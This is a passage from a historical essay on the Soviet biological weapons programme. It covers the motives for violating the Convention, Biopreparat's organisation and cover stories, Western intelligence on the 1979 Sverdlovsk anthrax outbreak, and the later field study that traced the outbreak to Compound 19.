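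American publications may have added to the suspicion. In November 1970 *Military Review*, a US Army journal for senior officers, led with a doctor's article about "ethnic weapons", hypothetical agents that would harm some populations and spare others. In the Soviet Union, such an article would almost always have meant that the government approved of the idea, and Zilinskas thinks Soviet officers read the American journal the same way. He also cites a 1977 article by two retired Soviet generals about American work on "genetic weapons", and writes that both articles undoubtedly reached Smirnov. The second came out about six years after the decision, so it is evidence only of what Soviet officers were saying by then.

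A visit in August 1972 has the same limitation. The American government had already let domestic and foreign reporters watch the destruction of its stocks. It then showed four Soviet officials, led by the health minister, Boris Petrovsky, around former weapons laboratories that it was handing over to the National Cancer Institute. Petrovsky complained of the visit's "superficiality". Nicholas Wade, who covered it for *Science*, thought the Russians might still suspect secret work. He noted that the conversion had hardly begun and that the building looked much as the Army had left it. The tour gave the visitors little reason to change their minds, and the Soviet program was already expanding.

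The beliefs of the most senior people are harder to establish. Zilinskas assumes that the heads of the KGB and of military intelligence saw enough raw reporting to know that the American programme had ended, but did not necessarily tell the officials below them. Military intelligence had a record of exaggerating American strength to help generals get money for their projects. Leitenberg found that Soviet intelligence never identified where in the United States the supposed work was going on, despite having two decades to look. But the lack of evidence may not have troubled people who were hiding a programme themselves. Wellerstein (2012), in *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, an account of a talk by Leitenberg, writes that the Soviets were certain the Americans were cheating because that is what they would have done themselves.

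Soviet public statements are not reliable evidence on any of this. From 1949 until the late 1980s, the Soviet government accused the United States of using biological weapons around the world, and Leitenberg describes every accusation as a fabrication.

### The American deception operation

The Americans themselves encouraged the belief. Starting in 1965, the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American research on chemical and biological weapons. According to Wellerstein, one part of this operation was an attempt to mislead the Soviet Union about which agent the Americans had tested near Johnston Island in the Pacific. After Nixon's announcement in November 1969, the operation also used a double agent for about a year and a half to tell Moscow that, contrary to what the president had said, the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme.

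Other government agencies did not know about the messages, according to Leitenberg. The National Security Council and the CIA found out in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. They would have been hard to retract because, as Wellerstein suggests, few people would believe a statement that part of their intelligence had been fabricated.

Historians disagree about how much damage this did, and Leitenberg himself has given more than one judgement. The 2012 book calls the operation a horrendous mistake. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, the book argues that the operation may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief that the American programme had never ended. The book goes further on anthrax. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes it as saying the deception "may have led to" the massive expansion of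 work on anthrax. Two years later Leitenberg told Congress that, in his view, the deception had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the Convention.

These statements can all be true. False intelligence could have strengthened a belief, or made officials order more of a particular weapon, without being the reason for the programme. But Leitenberg's evidence for his later view is suggestive. He points out that the Central Committee papers available to him never mention the American messages, though those papers date from 1986 to 1992 and might well not mention a report received in 1970. His interviews with former Politburo staff, diplomats and senior scientists are stronger evidence, although the officers who had used the intelligence were not talking.

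The deception could have had some influence, because the messages arrived in the two years before the Central Committee acted. But the 1967 decree shows that Soviet leaders were already preparing to match the American programme, which was real at the time. At most, the deception could have convinced them that nothing had changed after Nixon's announcement. It probably gave Smirnov a useful argument against colleagues who wanted to close his programme, but there is no sign that he or Ovchinnikov needed it as a motive.

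### Advantage and self-interest

A more cynical explanation is that Soviet leaders saw the American withdrawal as an opportunity. Zilinskas's summary of the military case tends to support this. In it, weapons that adversaries didn't know about, and so couldn't defend against, would give the Soviet Union the advantage of surprise and help it recover from a nuclear war faster than its enemies. A weapon can't deter an enemy who doesn't know it exists, so the secrecy counts against the idea that the programme was simply a response to an American threat. It doesn't rule that idea out, because a general could believe the Americans were cheating and still hope to surprise them.

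Zilinskas also connects the decision with détente, the easing of relations with the West that Brezhnev was pursuing against opposition at home. In *The Farewell Dossier*, Weiss quotes Brezhnev as telling the Politburo in 1971 that communists would have to "string along with the capitalists for a while" to get their credits and technology, while "massive military programs" continued. A large secret programme that used Western science would have suited that policy. But Brezhnev does not mention biological weapons in the quoted remarks, which would fit almost any Soviet arms programme of the decade.

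The interests of the scientists and officials best explain the timing. Biologists wanted to promote a new technique, and Smirnov wanted to save his programme. Leitenberg names a small group of senior academicians, the 15th Directorate and officials of the Military-Industrial Commission as the people who kept the new organisation going once it existed. But almost all the witnesses came from the scientific side, so they were likely to remember the scientists as the driving force. If Smirnov's officers ever speak, they may say that the General Staff wanted the weapons and that Ovchinnikov was a convenient expert.

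These explanations can all be true, because different people had to be persuaded. The biologists wanted funds. The doubters on the General Staff may well have believed the reports of American cheating, even if the people who supplied those reports did not. Because there were no inspections, no one had to choose between the treaty and the weapons.

### What were the weapons for?

Evidence that the General Staff had a definite plan for using biological weapons would support the military explanations, but the scientists could offer only educated guesses about such plans. They said the General Staff prepared for five kinds of war, from an all-out nuclear exchange to a local conventional conflict. Zilinskas finds the strongest case for biological weapons in the worst of these wars. If a nuclear exchange left the Soviet Union in worse condition than the United States, an epidemic among the surviving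 Americans might offset the disadvantage. Christopher Davis, who had debriefed Pasechnik for British intelligence, told PBS that the programme was strategic, with agents that could be launched against large civilian populations.

The Soviet Union seems to have had no way to attack the continental United States, apart from Alaska, with biological weapons. Leitenberg found that the weapons depended on aircraft that could not reach that far. He found no evidence that the Soviet Union ever had a biological warhead for an intercontinental missile, although other writers had reported one. He concluded that the targets must have been in Europe and its surroundings, or in China.

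Many of the scientists did name China, because they thought nuclear weapons alone might not be enough to counter its huge population. But according to Wellerstein, Leitenberg said in a 2012 talk that the Soviet Union had apparently not been thinking of using the weapons on China either. In his 2014 testimony, Leitenberg described China as a target because it was within range, which is not evidence that the Soviet Union planned to use the weapons there.

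It is also hard to establish whether the weapons were meant for the battlefield. The US Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat*, from the 1980s, judged that Soviet scientists were using biotechnology to make their agents more useful on the tactical battlefield. Leitenberg and Zilinskas later concluded that the Soviet Union had not developed any tactical biological weapons. Their book also considers the theory that the weapons were for sabotage or terrorism and had no military purpose.

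Someone in the Soviet state had at least thought about when the weapons would be needed, because it kept several factories ready to begin production within a year if a major war with the United States seemed likely. This is some evidence against the idea that the programme never had a settled purpose and the organisation simply kept itself going. Wellerstein finds that idea the most amusing possibility and would like to believe it, but he doubts that it is logical. Carus objects that the book describes only two delivery weapons, both for use from aircraft, and he finds it hard to believe that so massive a programme had such limited military capabilities. He thinks it more likely that important parts remain hidden.

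Ovchinnikov's argument had little effect on what the army stockpiled. According to Leitenberg, the Soviet Union had tested thirteen agents and the means of delivering them by 1990, but its stockpiles still contained no genetically modified strains.

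## How large was the programme, and how was it hidden?

By the late 1980s the Soviet programme had about fifty facilities and perhaps 70,000 employees, far more than any other country's. Very few of them were cleared to know that its purpose was to make weapons. Most were told that they worked for the civilian drug industry or on secret defences against an American attack. The programme's results were less impressive than its size, and the biological warhead for intercontinental missiles that some writers describe probably never existed.

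### The organisation

The 15th Directorate, a small office, directed military research, testing and production. The Military-Industrial Commission supervised everything from building the plants to the finished weapon. Several ministries below them shared the work. *Bioweapons from Russia* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1999) reported the staff figures in the table, which come from Alibek.

| Body | Main sites | Purpose | Staff, according to Alibek |
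|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Defence | Institutes at Kirov, Zagorsk and Sverdlovsk; a test site on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea | Developing, making and testing weapons | 15,000 |
| Biopreparat | Institutes at Obolensk, Koltsovo, Leningrad and Lyubuchany; a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan | Applying genetic engineering to weapons; standby production | 40,000 |
| Ministry of Agriculture | Institutes at Vladimir, Pokrov, Golitsino, Otar and Tashkent | Weapons against livestock and crops | 10,000 |
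| Ministry of Health | The anti-plague institutes | Mainly defence | No figure |
| Academy of Sciences | Four or five institutes | Supporting research | Hundreds |

Generals ran Biopreparat for most of its existence, although it was supposed to be civilian. V. I. Ogarkov was its first head, and Yuri Kalinin led it from 1980. *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret* (Urban, 1993), an article based on the first press interview with Pasechnik, describes how its institutes specialised. Obolensk handled dangerous bacteria at a safe distance from Moscow, while Koltsovo in Siberia worked on viruses. Pasechnik's institute was in the middle of Leningrad, so its staff used harmless vaccine strains.

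The main programmes had codenames. Ferment covered weapons against people, Ecology covered weapons against animals and plants, and Problem 5 was the defensive programme. Within Ferment, the Bonfire project sought agents that existing medicines and vaccines would not stop. Factor was meant to produce more severe or unfamiliar illnesses, and Hunter and Chimera were meant to combine features of different organisms.

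Published lists of these names sometimes differ. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia's Major Elements of the Soviet BW Program (1973-1992)* (2011) gives the description of the agricultural programme under Ferment and the name of a cattle virus beside Ecology, apparently because the entries slipped by a row. It also lists Bonfire as a project on toxins. Some accounts attribute Flute, which dealt with substances for assassinations and special operations, to the KGB, and others to the Ministry of Health.

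### When was Biopreparat founded?

Writers date Biopreparat to 1971, 1973 or 1974, largely because they count from different steps. Chas Bartolome's *Biopreparat* (2022) gives 1971, the year a top-secret edict ordered its creation. Urban and the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) page *Biopreparat* give 1973, the year of the decrees that set up the 15th Directorate and of the first joint decree that Ivanov mentioned in his interview.

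The Main Administration of the Microbiological Industry created Biopreparat on 24 April 1974 by issuing Order 131. Two months later, Biopreparat received several existing plants. April 1974 is the best date for its creation because the order's number, day and issuing body are known, whereas the 1971 edict is still secret. The Soviet government therefore decided on Biopreparat before it signed the Convention, and created it two years after signing, eleven months before the Convention came into force.

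Much of the weapons work began later still. In 1975 Pasechnik accepted the offer to run the Leningrad institute, and he then spent years fighting the bureaucracy for staff, equipment and buildings. He told Urban that the institute did not start work in earnest until 1980, five years after the Convention came into force.

### Counting people and buildings

The common estimate of 30,000 to 40,000 employees refers to Biopreparat alone. Estimates above 50,000 usually cover the whole programme. Alibek's total of 70,000 includes 55,000 people at Biopreparat and the Ministry of Defence and 10,000 at the agricultural institutes. The other 5,000 would have to come from the remaining ministries and the Academy.

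Pasechnik gave a lower figure for Biopreparat, 25,000 employees and a budget of 100 million roubles a year in the 1980s. He ran one institute and left in 1989, whereas Alibek was the organisation's first deputy head until 1992 and was better placed to know its total size. They may also have been describing different years, because Biopreparat grew quickly after 1985 as it took on more of the civilian drug industry. Neither man's figure can be checked against personnel records.

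It is harder to say how many of these people worked on weapons. Only about 9,000 of Biopreparat's 40,000 employees were scientists and engineers. FAS describes the staff as split roughly evenly between work on new weapons and work on cures. Another estimate is that only about 15 per cent of the work at the institutes was civilian, and that managers kept it going as cover. Both could be roughly right if the FAS description includes the factories that made ordinary medicines. In either case, a total of 70,000 includes many people who never worked on a weapon.

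Counts of facilities vary for similar reasons. Leitenberg gives 40 to 50 for the whole programme, plus the test site. *Issues in Science and Technology* gives 47 outside the military and five within it. Alibek's memoir, *Biohazard*, mentions more than forty sites, and some lists count about 45 in Biopreparat alone, including design bureaus and instrument makers. An earlier paper by Zilinskas lists only four major offensive facilities under the Ministry of Defence: the three institutes and the island. The fifth in other counts is probably the Military Medical Academy in Leningrad, which seems to have done only defensive work.

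Whichever count is right, no other state is known to have run anything comparable. The programme was also the longest of the twentieth century. Chas Bartolome estimates that it lasted about 65 years, compared with 27 for the American programme and 13 for the Japanese.

### Factories in reserve

The Soviet Union relied on mobilisation capacity, factories that could switch to making biological weapons when ordered, rather than a permanent wartime stockpile. Leitenberg counts at least seven or eight of these factories, which together could have produced thousands of tons of agent.

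This arrangement was older than both Biopreparat and the Convention. Construction of a plant at Berdsk, near Novosibirsk, began in 1957, and a decree of August 1958 ordered another at Omutninsk. Both were to make ordinary microbiological products in peacetime. A technical bureau under the Ministry of Defence, also founded in 1958, kept the military sections of such plants ready for use. In 1974 Biopreparat took over the two plants and most of the bureau's senior staff. The Soviet state had been hiding weapons capacity inside civilian factories for about fifteen years before it signed the treaty, and it evaded the Convention by extending that practice.

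Estimates of how much the factories could make vary widely. The best-supported figure is for Stepnogorsk, which took over production from the military plant at Sverdlovsk after the anthrax accident there in 1979. Historians estimate that Stepnogorsk could have made about 300 tonnes of anthrax agent in ten months. But Issues in Science and Technology reports that by 1987 the whole complex could make 200 kilograms of anthrax or plague bacteria a week, or about ten tonnes a year. The lower figure may refer to a different product or to fewer plants, but the article does not specify. Both are estimates of what the factories could have produced in an emergency. They are a poor guide to the actual stockpile, for which there is no reliable figure.

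### Tested, stockpiled and imagined

According to defectors, Soviet military microbiologists researched about fifty agents and made weapons from about a dozen. Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for military industry, gave Gorbachev a similar figure in May 1990, writing that the Ministry of Defence had twelve such agents by 1985, along with the means of using them. Zaikov's memorandum was selective, but he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the total. Leitenberg's count of thirteen tested agents by 1990 is also close. Zilinskas lists fifteen for the later programme, but four of those were for use against livestock.

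By 1990 some of the genetically modified strains were tested and ready, though none was in the stockpile yet. Others were further behind, including a strain of plague that would resist antibiotics. Biopreparat's council ordered intensive work on it in 1984, and Pasechnik said it was still unfinished when he left in 1989. In 1992 the British and American foreign ministers wrote to their Russian counterpart that work was under way to allow industrial production of such a strain. If their information was correct, the project had advanced, but the strain was not yet in industrial production.

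Alibek's claim that Biopreparat was "more successful than the Kremlin had ever dared to hope" is therefore hard to accept for its weapons. It may be fair for its research, although Leitenberg found that virtually every line of that research followed one already visible in the American programme before 1969. The Ministry of Defence was not especially enthusiastic about the new biology, and its institutes partly kept to the older methods.

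The claim that the Soviet Union had a biological warhead for an intercontinental missile has been repeated more often than the evidence justifies. Alibek wrote of a 1988 plan to arm the SS-18, a heavy Soviet missile, with biological agents, and described it as new. Work on a warhead for that missile had started in the 1970s, but it stalled and was never completed. There is evidence of only one related test of an intercontinental missile, an older SS-11, sometime between 1974 and 1979. Alibek did not mention a finished SS-18 warhead in his debriefings after he defected, and American intelligence agencies do not believe there was one.

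Leitenberg found no evidence of a missile warhead, but this is not conclusive because the military archives are closed. Still, the known delivery systems were bombs and spray tanks for aircraft, and only about twenty medium bombers were equipped for spraying. The Soviet Union probably wanted a missile warhead and worked on one, but did not succeed.

Estimates of the weapons' effects are also less certain than they sound. Pasechnik told Urban that plague bombs could kill about half the people in a city of 100,000, but this was an expert's projection, since nobody had used the weapons in war. He doubted that they would be much use on a battlefield, because a battle could be over before anyone fell ill.

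### Cover stories inside cover stories

Biopreparat's best protection was that much of its civilian business was real. The open 1974 edict on biotechnology gave the Soviet government a public reason to spend money on laboratories and fermentation plants. By 1988 Biopreparat had at least forty facilities in fifteen cities and controlled the domestic production of vaccines, antibiotics and other essential medicines. Alibek, who helped run the weapons work, was also one of Biopreparat's main contacts with Western drug companies.

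Soviet officials called a cover story a legend, and each Biopreparat institute had two. The open legend was that the institute did civilian research. Local people and junior staff heard this version, and it was believable because some of the work was civilian. But employees could see the guards, and some knew that their laboratories handled dangerous microbes for the army, which the open legend could not explain.

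Those employees were given a closed legend, that the institute was secretly developing defences against biological attack. This explained the military's interest and the secrecy. It was also plausible, because Problem 5 really existed and Soviet scientists were secretive even about defensive work. Researchers in the anti-plague institutes published some studies that would count as defensive, but Zilinskas found that the Soviet literature never described them that way. Someone who saw through the open legend was therefore likely to accept the closed one as the real secret and look no further.

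Only people with a special authorisation, known as F clearance, officially knew that the work was offensive. The clearance system was better at keeping others from proving this than from suspecting it. Domaradskij said that a person would have to be practically a baby not to understand the purpose. Pasechnik described many of his colleagues as cynical, and told Urban that they had well-paid jobs and saw no reason to change.

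Each institute had two KGB departments, which handled security and communications and kept the documents, including the "recipe" books that set out the procedures for each weapon. Institutes used post office box numbers instead of addresses, and the 15th Directorate was Post Office Box A-1968. Many secret Soviet organisations did this, so a box number did not reveal that a place worked on biology. Officials referred to biological weapons only as "special problems" in papers for the Politburo and the Central Committee.

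The government also kept its own scientists from learning much about the Convention. When *Pravda*, the Communist Party's newspaper, reported in 1975 that the Convention had come into force, it left out Article I, which contains the ban, and Article II, which requires states to destroy their stocks.

Superiors at the Ministry of Defence's institutes told their scientists about the Convention, but said that the Americans were breaking it and that the scientists' duty was to defend the motherland. Biopreparat's scientists say that nobody told them about it. Pasechnik claimed he learned that his work violated a treaty only after he defected. As a former director, he had reason to claim ignorance, and he could have looked the matter up when he travelled abroad on business. But several of his colleagues gave similar accounts, which *Pravda*'s omissions make more credible.

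In 1990, only four of the top Soviet leaders were supposed to know everything about the programme: Gorbachev, Zaikov, the defence minister Dmitri Yazov and the KGB chairman Vladimir Kryuchkov. Senior officials in the Military-Industrial Commission presumably knew as well.

### One institute, four versions

The virus institute at Koltsovo, known as Vector, had about 4,200 employees, of whom about thirty, or less than one per cent, held F clearance. If the proportion was similar across Biopreparat, fewer than 300 of its 40,000 employees would have officially known its purpose, though the share may well have been higher elsewhere. Vector's security briefings are not public, so some of what its staff heard has to be inferred from other institutes.

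A cleaner at Vector would have heard the open legend, which was that the institute did molecular biology and studied viruses for medicine. She could see that some of its work was civilian. She did not need to know why its postal address was a number, and it would have been unwise to ask.

A scientist without F clearance would have heard that the institute was secretly working on protection against biological weapons. At a briefing, a KGB officer would have told him that the United States was still developing such weapons, which made the defensive story more convincing. He might have spent years studying one property of one virus without seeing how colleagues used his results. One of the thirty people with clearance would have known that the aim was a weapon, and the same claim about the United States would have been the justification.

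The director had to know more, because he answered for the results, but even he may not have been told the purpose plainly. Nobody told Pasechnik directly why his institute in Leningrad was being set up, and he worked out the aims from top-secret papers that arrived later. Directors could also learn a good deal from Biopreparat's council, which set research priorities and once discussed using disease for sabotage.

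Vector was closed to foreign visitors for most of its existence, and the American and British experts who began visiting Biopreparat's sites in January 1991 met with denials. The closest earlier example of such a visit was in October 1989, when the US National Academy of Sciences sent a small group of scientists led by Lederberg to a different institution, the Institute of Military Medicine in Leningrad. According to the Academy's record of the trip, the director, Major General Victor Vladimirov, said that his institute did no classified work, made nothing in large quantities and researched protection against infectious disease. The Americans were the first foreigners to enter the institute, and they later heard that the Chief of the General Staff had given permission.

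Vladimirov may have been telling the truth about his own institute. Nothing in the Academy's record points to offensive work there, and military medical research in Leningrad seems to have been defensive, which made the institute a good place to show foreigners. The visitors saw several laboratories in four hours and were pleased with the director's openness, but they learned nothing about Pasechnik's institute in the same city. Pasechnik defected later that month.

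### What Moscow told other governments

The day before the visit, the same American group had met Soviet scientists in Moscow to discuss how to strengthen the Convention. Vadim Ivanov led the Soviet side. By his own later account, his institute was among those that carried out the secret decrees on biology. His delegation proposed that each country set up a committee to inspect both countries. It also asked about American private firms and overseas laboratories, where Soviet intelligence claimed the United States was hiding its programme.

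The two sides then discussed limits on how much of each agent a country could keep for research. Colonel Rayevskiy, a Soviet delegate, objected that the American scheme would permit as much as 500 tons of anthrax. At that time the Stepnogorsk plant was ready to make hundreds of tonnes on order. The record does not show whether Rayevskiy knew this. Under the clearance system, he could have objected in good faith, which would have made him more convincing.

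Official statements had been false since the Convention came into force. In 1975 the Soviet Union announced that it had nothing to destroy or convert because it possessed no biological weapons. It also took part in the yearly confidence-building declarations, and declared only a defensive programme throughout Gorbachev's time in office. This was the closed legend, now told to foreign governments, and it could explain laboratories that satellites or travellers might notice.

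Each false Soviet statement made the next one harder to avoid. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry circulated a cautious proposal to fifteen officials. The ministry wanted to tell the West that the cause of the Sverdlovsk outbreak was under investigation, and to exchange some information with the United States. Yazov objected that this would contradict all earlier Soviet statements that the country had never had biological weapons. Hoffman recounts that the deputy foreign minister, Viktor Karpov, withdrew the wording the next day. Kataev and another official on the Central Committee's staff complained that Karpov had had "no right to disclose" such information.

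When Alibek later brought Karpov a draft reply to the Anglo-American démarche of May 1990, Karpov said he knew that "none of what is written here is true". The denials still continued, and in August Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, met his American counterpart with prepared notes that included the sentence "We have no biological weapons."

Russia was more truthful in 1992. Yeltsin banned the offensive work by decree in April, and some months later the Foreign Ministry gave the United Nations a declaration confirming that such work had taken place at Leningrad, Obolensk and Koltsovo. Officials insisted that it had stopped on the day of the decree. The declaration fell well short of the full account that the confidence-building measures call for, and Russia has never supplied one.

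The admission did not change what the institutes' managers told visitors. In December 1992 Urban went to Pasechnik's old institute, which the Foreign Ministry had just named to the United Nations. Yevgeny Sventitsky, the new director, told him that the institute had "never had any direct contact with making biological weapons". Urban pointed out that officials in Moscow had already confirmed the opposite, but the managers kept to their story. Another scientist whispered to him not to believe the director.

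## What did other governments suspect, and why did nothing follow?

From 1980 the American government thought the Soviet Union was probably violating the Convention, and it pressed Moscow about this for the rest of the decade. Its case depended mainly on one accident, the escape of anthrax spores from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in April 1979. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and by 1988 they had convinced several Western scientists that this was plausible. No government complained to the Security Council or asked for a meeting of the Convention's parties. The plant belonged to the Ministry of Defence, so even proving the charge would have revealed little about Biopreparat.

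### What intelligence could see

Few people in Western governments were still looking for biological weapons in the late 1970s. In *Nuclear blindness*, Davis (1999) recalls that once the Convention existed, governments closed intelligence desks, cut budgets, and transferred or retired the staff who understood the subject. In 1979 a senior British official called the threat "nebulous". Davis was one of the government experts who later struggled to be heard, so he may overstate the neglect, but Leitenberg and Zilinskas also thought poorly of American reporting from those years.

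American analysts had long suspected the military compound in Sverdlovsk. Satellite photographs of its buildings could not show whether the people inside were making vaccines or weapons.

The first news of an accident came from a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt in October 1979, according to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, a collection of declassified documents (Wampler and Blanton, 2001). As more reports appeared, US analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from that spring. They found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the compound, and of a visit to the city by the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov. The United States had therefore held relevant evidence for months without recognising it.

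Official judgements became much firmer that winter.

| Date | Who made the judgement | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| October 1979 | CIA | Not enough evidence to blame the deaths on an illegal stock |
| 3 March 1980 | Defense Intelligence Agency, internal report | Evidence "points strongly" to an illegal stock, and probably to developing or producing weapons |
| March 1980 | Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee | "High probability" of an active programme at Sverdlovsk; the State Department dissents |
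| October 1981 | The committee's working group, as an Army paper reported it | "High probability" that some anthrax for weapons remained; an active programme "possible" |
| 1986 | Defense Intelligence Agency, public booklet | Soviet work exceeds anything that peaceful purposes could justify |

The Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* (1980) argued that the number of victims and the nature of the accident suggested the compound had held more of the agent than any peaceful purpose required. The committee considered other explanations, including a mishap in making or testing a vaccine, and rejected them. The State Department agreed that weapons stocks were involved but saw too little evidence that the plant was still producing them. Holding such stocks would by itself have violated the convention.

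This argument was weak because nobody in Washington knew how many people had died. The first reports put the number at 40 to 60, while an Air Force summary from about September 1980 gave a range of 200 to 2,000. Much of the information was second-hand. Two dentists, for instance, passed on what doctors in the city had told them, and other informants described a gas explosion or an accident at a chemical factory. The Army paper of October 1981 described the committee's view more cautiously than the original assessment had, either because the analysts had become less sure or because the Army chose its words more carefully. Public accusations still became more frequent over the following years.

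Wampler and Blanton point out that those accusations understated the problem. The documents they summarise are mostly about Sverdlovsk, and the first to describe Biopreparat is a memorandum from September 1992. Some of the earlier documents are heavily censored, so analysts may have known more than the released text shows.

### The accident and the protests

The spores escaped from a base called Compound 19 on 2 April 1979. People from the Soviet programme later said that maintenance workers had failed to replace a filter in a vent at the anthrax production plant. The first known victims fell ill two days later, and laboratory tests identified anthrax about a week after that. Health officials offered vaccine to 59,000 people. Fire brigades washed buildings and trees, police shot stray dogs, and posters warned residents about uninspected meat. The KGB confiscated the hospital records.

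The American ambassador raised the outbreak with the Soviet Foreign Ministry on 17 March 1980, during the convention's first review conference in Geneva. A State Department spokesman announced "disturbing indications" of a violation. Time's *Infected meat or a weapon?* (1980) treated the announcement as another case of the Carter administration overreacting and sending conflicting signals.

Moscow replied three days later, and the U.S. Embassy in Moscow's *Soviet Reply to Démarche on Sverdlovsk BW Incident* (1980) gives the text. The ministry confirmed an outbreak of anthrax but said that people had caught the intestinal form from meat sold without veterinary inspection. It denied that there had been a quarantine. It also said that the outbreak was natural and so had nothing to do with the Convention, and that the United States seemed to want to "cast a shadow" on the treaty during its review.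 The official who delivered the reply complained that everything the ambassador had said on 17 March was in the newspapers within a day.

Both governments could claim to be following Article V, which does not specify how much a government must disclose. The Soviet Union considered its explanation enough to meet this obligation. The United States found the explanation implausible and wanted medical and veterinary specialists from both countries to meet. In October 1980 the secretary of state, Edmund Muskie, proposed this to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Muskie reported in *Message From Secretary of State Muskie to President Carter* that Dobrynin said they had discussed Sverdlovsk "hundreds of times" and saw no use in discussing it further. The United States made a third démarche in 1981. Sims calls the whole exchange a "dialogue of the deaf".

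Soviet officials became more forthcoming under Gorbachev, though they still admitted nothing. At the second review conference, in 1986, one of them mentioned a report on the outbreak. The U.S. Embassy in Moscow asked for it and received two and a half pages. The embassy asked for more in July 1988 and reported that a Soviet diplomat wondered whether the request was official, since it had come as an informal paper instead of a diplomatic note.

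According to the U.S. Embassy in Moscow's *Soviets Provide More Info on Sverdlovsk* (1988), the Foreign Ministry supplied a 21-page study a month later. The ministry maintained that it had no obligation to supply the study. It also asked for a fuller list of the laboratories doing biological defence work for the Pentagon.

The new yearly declarations gave the Americans something specific to ask about. In October 1987 the Soviet Union declared a military microbiology institute with a branch in Sverdlovsk, which it described as defensive. Washington asked whether the branch was in the suspect compound, and Moscow supplied a location in August 1988 and corrected it in December. The U.S. State Department's *Demarche to Soviets on the Biological Weapons Convention* (1989) shows that American officials were still asking about the site in May 1989, ten years after the accident. They now made the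 very modest request that the two governments exchange lists of scientific papers their high-security laboratories had already published.

### Yellow rain

In the early 1980s the American government made a second, more dramatic charge, that the Soviet Union had given fungal toxins to its allies in South-East Asia. The press called the supposed weapon "yellow rain". A CIA estimate of February 1982 concluded that this hypothesis best fitted all the evidence, and that thousands of people had died in Laos, Vietnam and Cambodia since at least 1976. If the charge was true, the Soviet Union was supplying banned weapons for use in war.

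Meselson, the Harvard biologist, and other scientists argued that the yellow spots were bee droppings. Wampler and Blanton say the accusation was ultimately unsubstantiated, and nothing historians have since learned about the Soviet programme indicates that it produced these toxins.

The evidence on Sverdlovsk was much stronger than the evidence on yellow rain, because the Soviet government admitted an anthrax outbreak and the city contained a suspected weapons plant. But American officials presented the two charges together. State Department lawyers considered both in the same memorandum in about 1982, and the Defense Intelligence Agency was still repeating the yellow rain charge in its booklet in 1986. Anyone who had followed the argument over yellow rain had reason to distrust the same agencies about anthrax. Wampler and Blanton think that the yellow rain dispute probably strengthened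 Meselson's doubts. Its influence on other governments is harder to show.

### The doctors' account

In 1980 the CIA had asked Meselson to examine its evidence on Sverdlovsk, and he was sceptical from the start. To explain why the deaths had continued for nearly two months, analysts supposed that some victims had inhaled spores and that others had later eaten meat from animals infected by the same release. But Meselson noticed that the agency's sources described no intestinal cases, and he wondered how reliable those sources were. An American professor who had worked in Sverdlovsk from mid-April, about two weeks after the release, also told him that he had seen nothing unusual.

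In August 1986 Meselson spent three days in Moscow with four doctors who had dealt with the outbreak. *Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak* (Meselson, 1986) records their account. They attributed the disease to a 29-ton batch of animal feed made from slaughterhouse waste, which a plant outside the city had failed to sterilise. They said farmers bought the feed in late March and sold the meat privately after their animals fell ill. The doctors counted 96 human cases and attributed all 64 deaths to intestinal anthrax. They showed him autopsy photographs of damaged intestines and said the inner surface of the lungs had been clear in every case.

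The account was detailed, and much of it was true. Anthrax did occur naturally in the region, animals had died of it that spring, and the number of deaths was nearly right. But Meselson recorded that no two patients came from the same household, which is surprising if families were sharing infected meat. It was also odd that about 30 per cent of the patients worked at one ceramics factory. The doctors' explanation was that the factory had sold its workers meat from an infected carcass.

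In April 1988, three senior Soviet health officials presented the same explanation in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge, Massachusetts. Meselson, who had arranged the visit, called it "completely plausible and consistent" with what scientists knew about anthrax. He had been more guarded a few months earlier, when he told the U.S. Embassy in Moscow that the story was plausible but that this did not settle whether it was true. In 1989 he went further and testified to the Senate that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation.

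American intelligence agencies were not persuaded. A CIA report of May 1988, subtitled "The Deception Continues", criticised the Soviet claim that so many victims were men partly because the head of a household always got the largest portion of meat. The State Department had already complained in 1986 that Meselson failed to ask "tough questions" and that private scientists were learning more than the American government was. The department's *Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (1988), a cable to the embassy, asked Moscow to provide such information through official channels and in a form that others could check.

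Meselson misjudged the evidence, but he kept asking to visit Sverdlovsk. The doctors controlled every record and photograph he saw, and neither he nor the CIA could check their account from outside the city.

### The field study

The Russian government finally let Meselson bring a team to Sverdlovsk in June 1992, and the team returned in August 1993. By then Yeltsin, who had been the region's Party chief in 1979, had said publicly that the KGB admitted the military was to blame. He gave no details, and the chairman of his disarmament committee doubted that the military was responsible.

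Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues reconstructed the epidemic in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) without the confiscated hospital records. They started from a list of 68 dead that the government had compiled from KGB files to compensate families. They compared it with gravestones, surviving hospital lists and the notes of pathologists who had carried out 42 autopsies. They also interviewed relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, as well as nine survivors or their families, to find out where each patient had been in early April. Olga Yampolskaya, a co-author, was among the four doctors who had told Meselson in 1986 that contaminated meat caused the outbreak.

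The team identified 77 patients, 66 of whom had died. They knew where 66 of the 77 lived and worked, and mapped where each had probably been during the day in the week of 2 April. Fifty-seven of these locations were in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three other patients lived in the strip but worked elsewhere. Farther south, livestock had died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, one of them 50 kilometres away.

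Five of the victims made it possible to date the exposure, because they lived and worked outside the affected area but had attended army reserve classes at the neighbouring base, starting on 2 April. The first recorded patient fell ill on 4 April. Airport records show that in this interval the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April, from early morning until evening. For the rest of the month, the wind came from that direction in fewer than 2 per cent of the readings.

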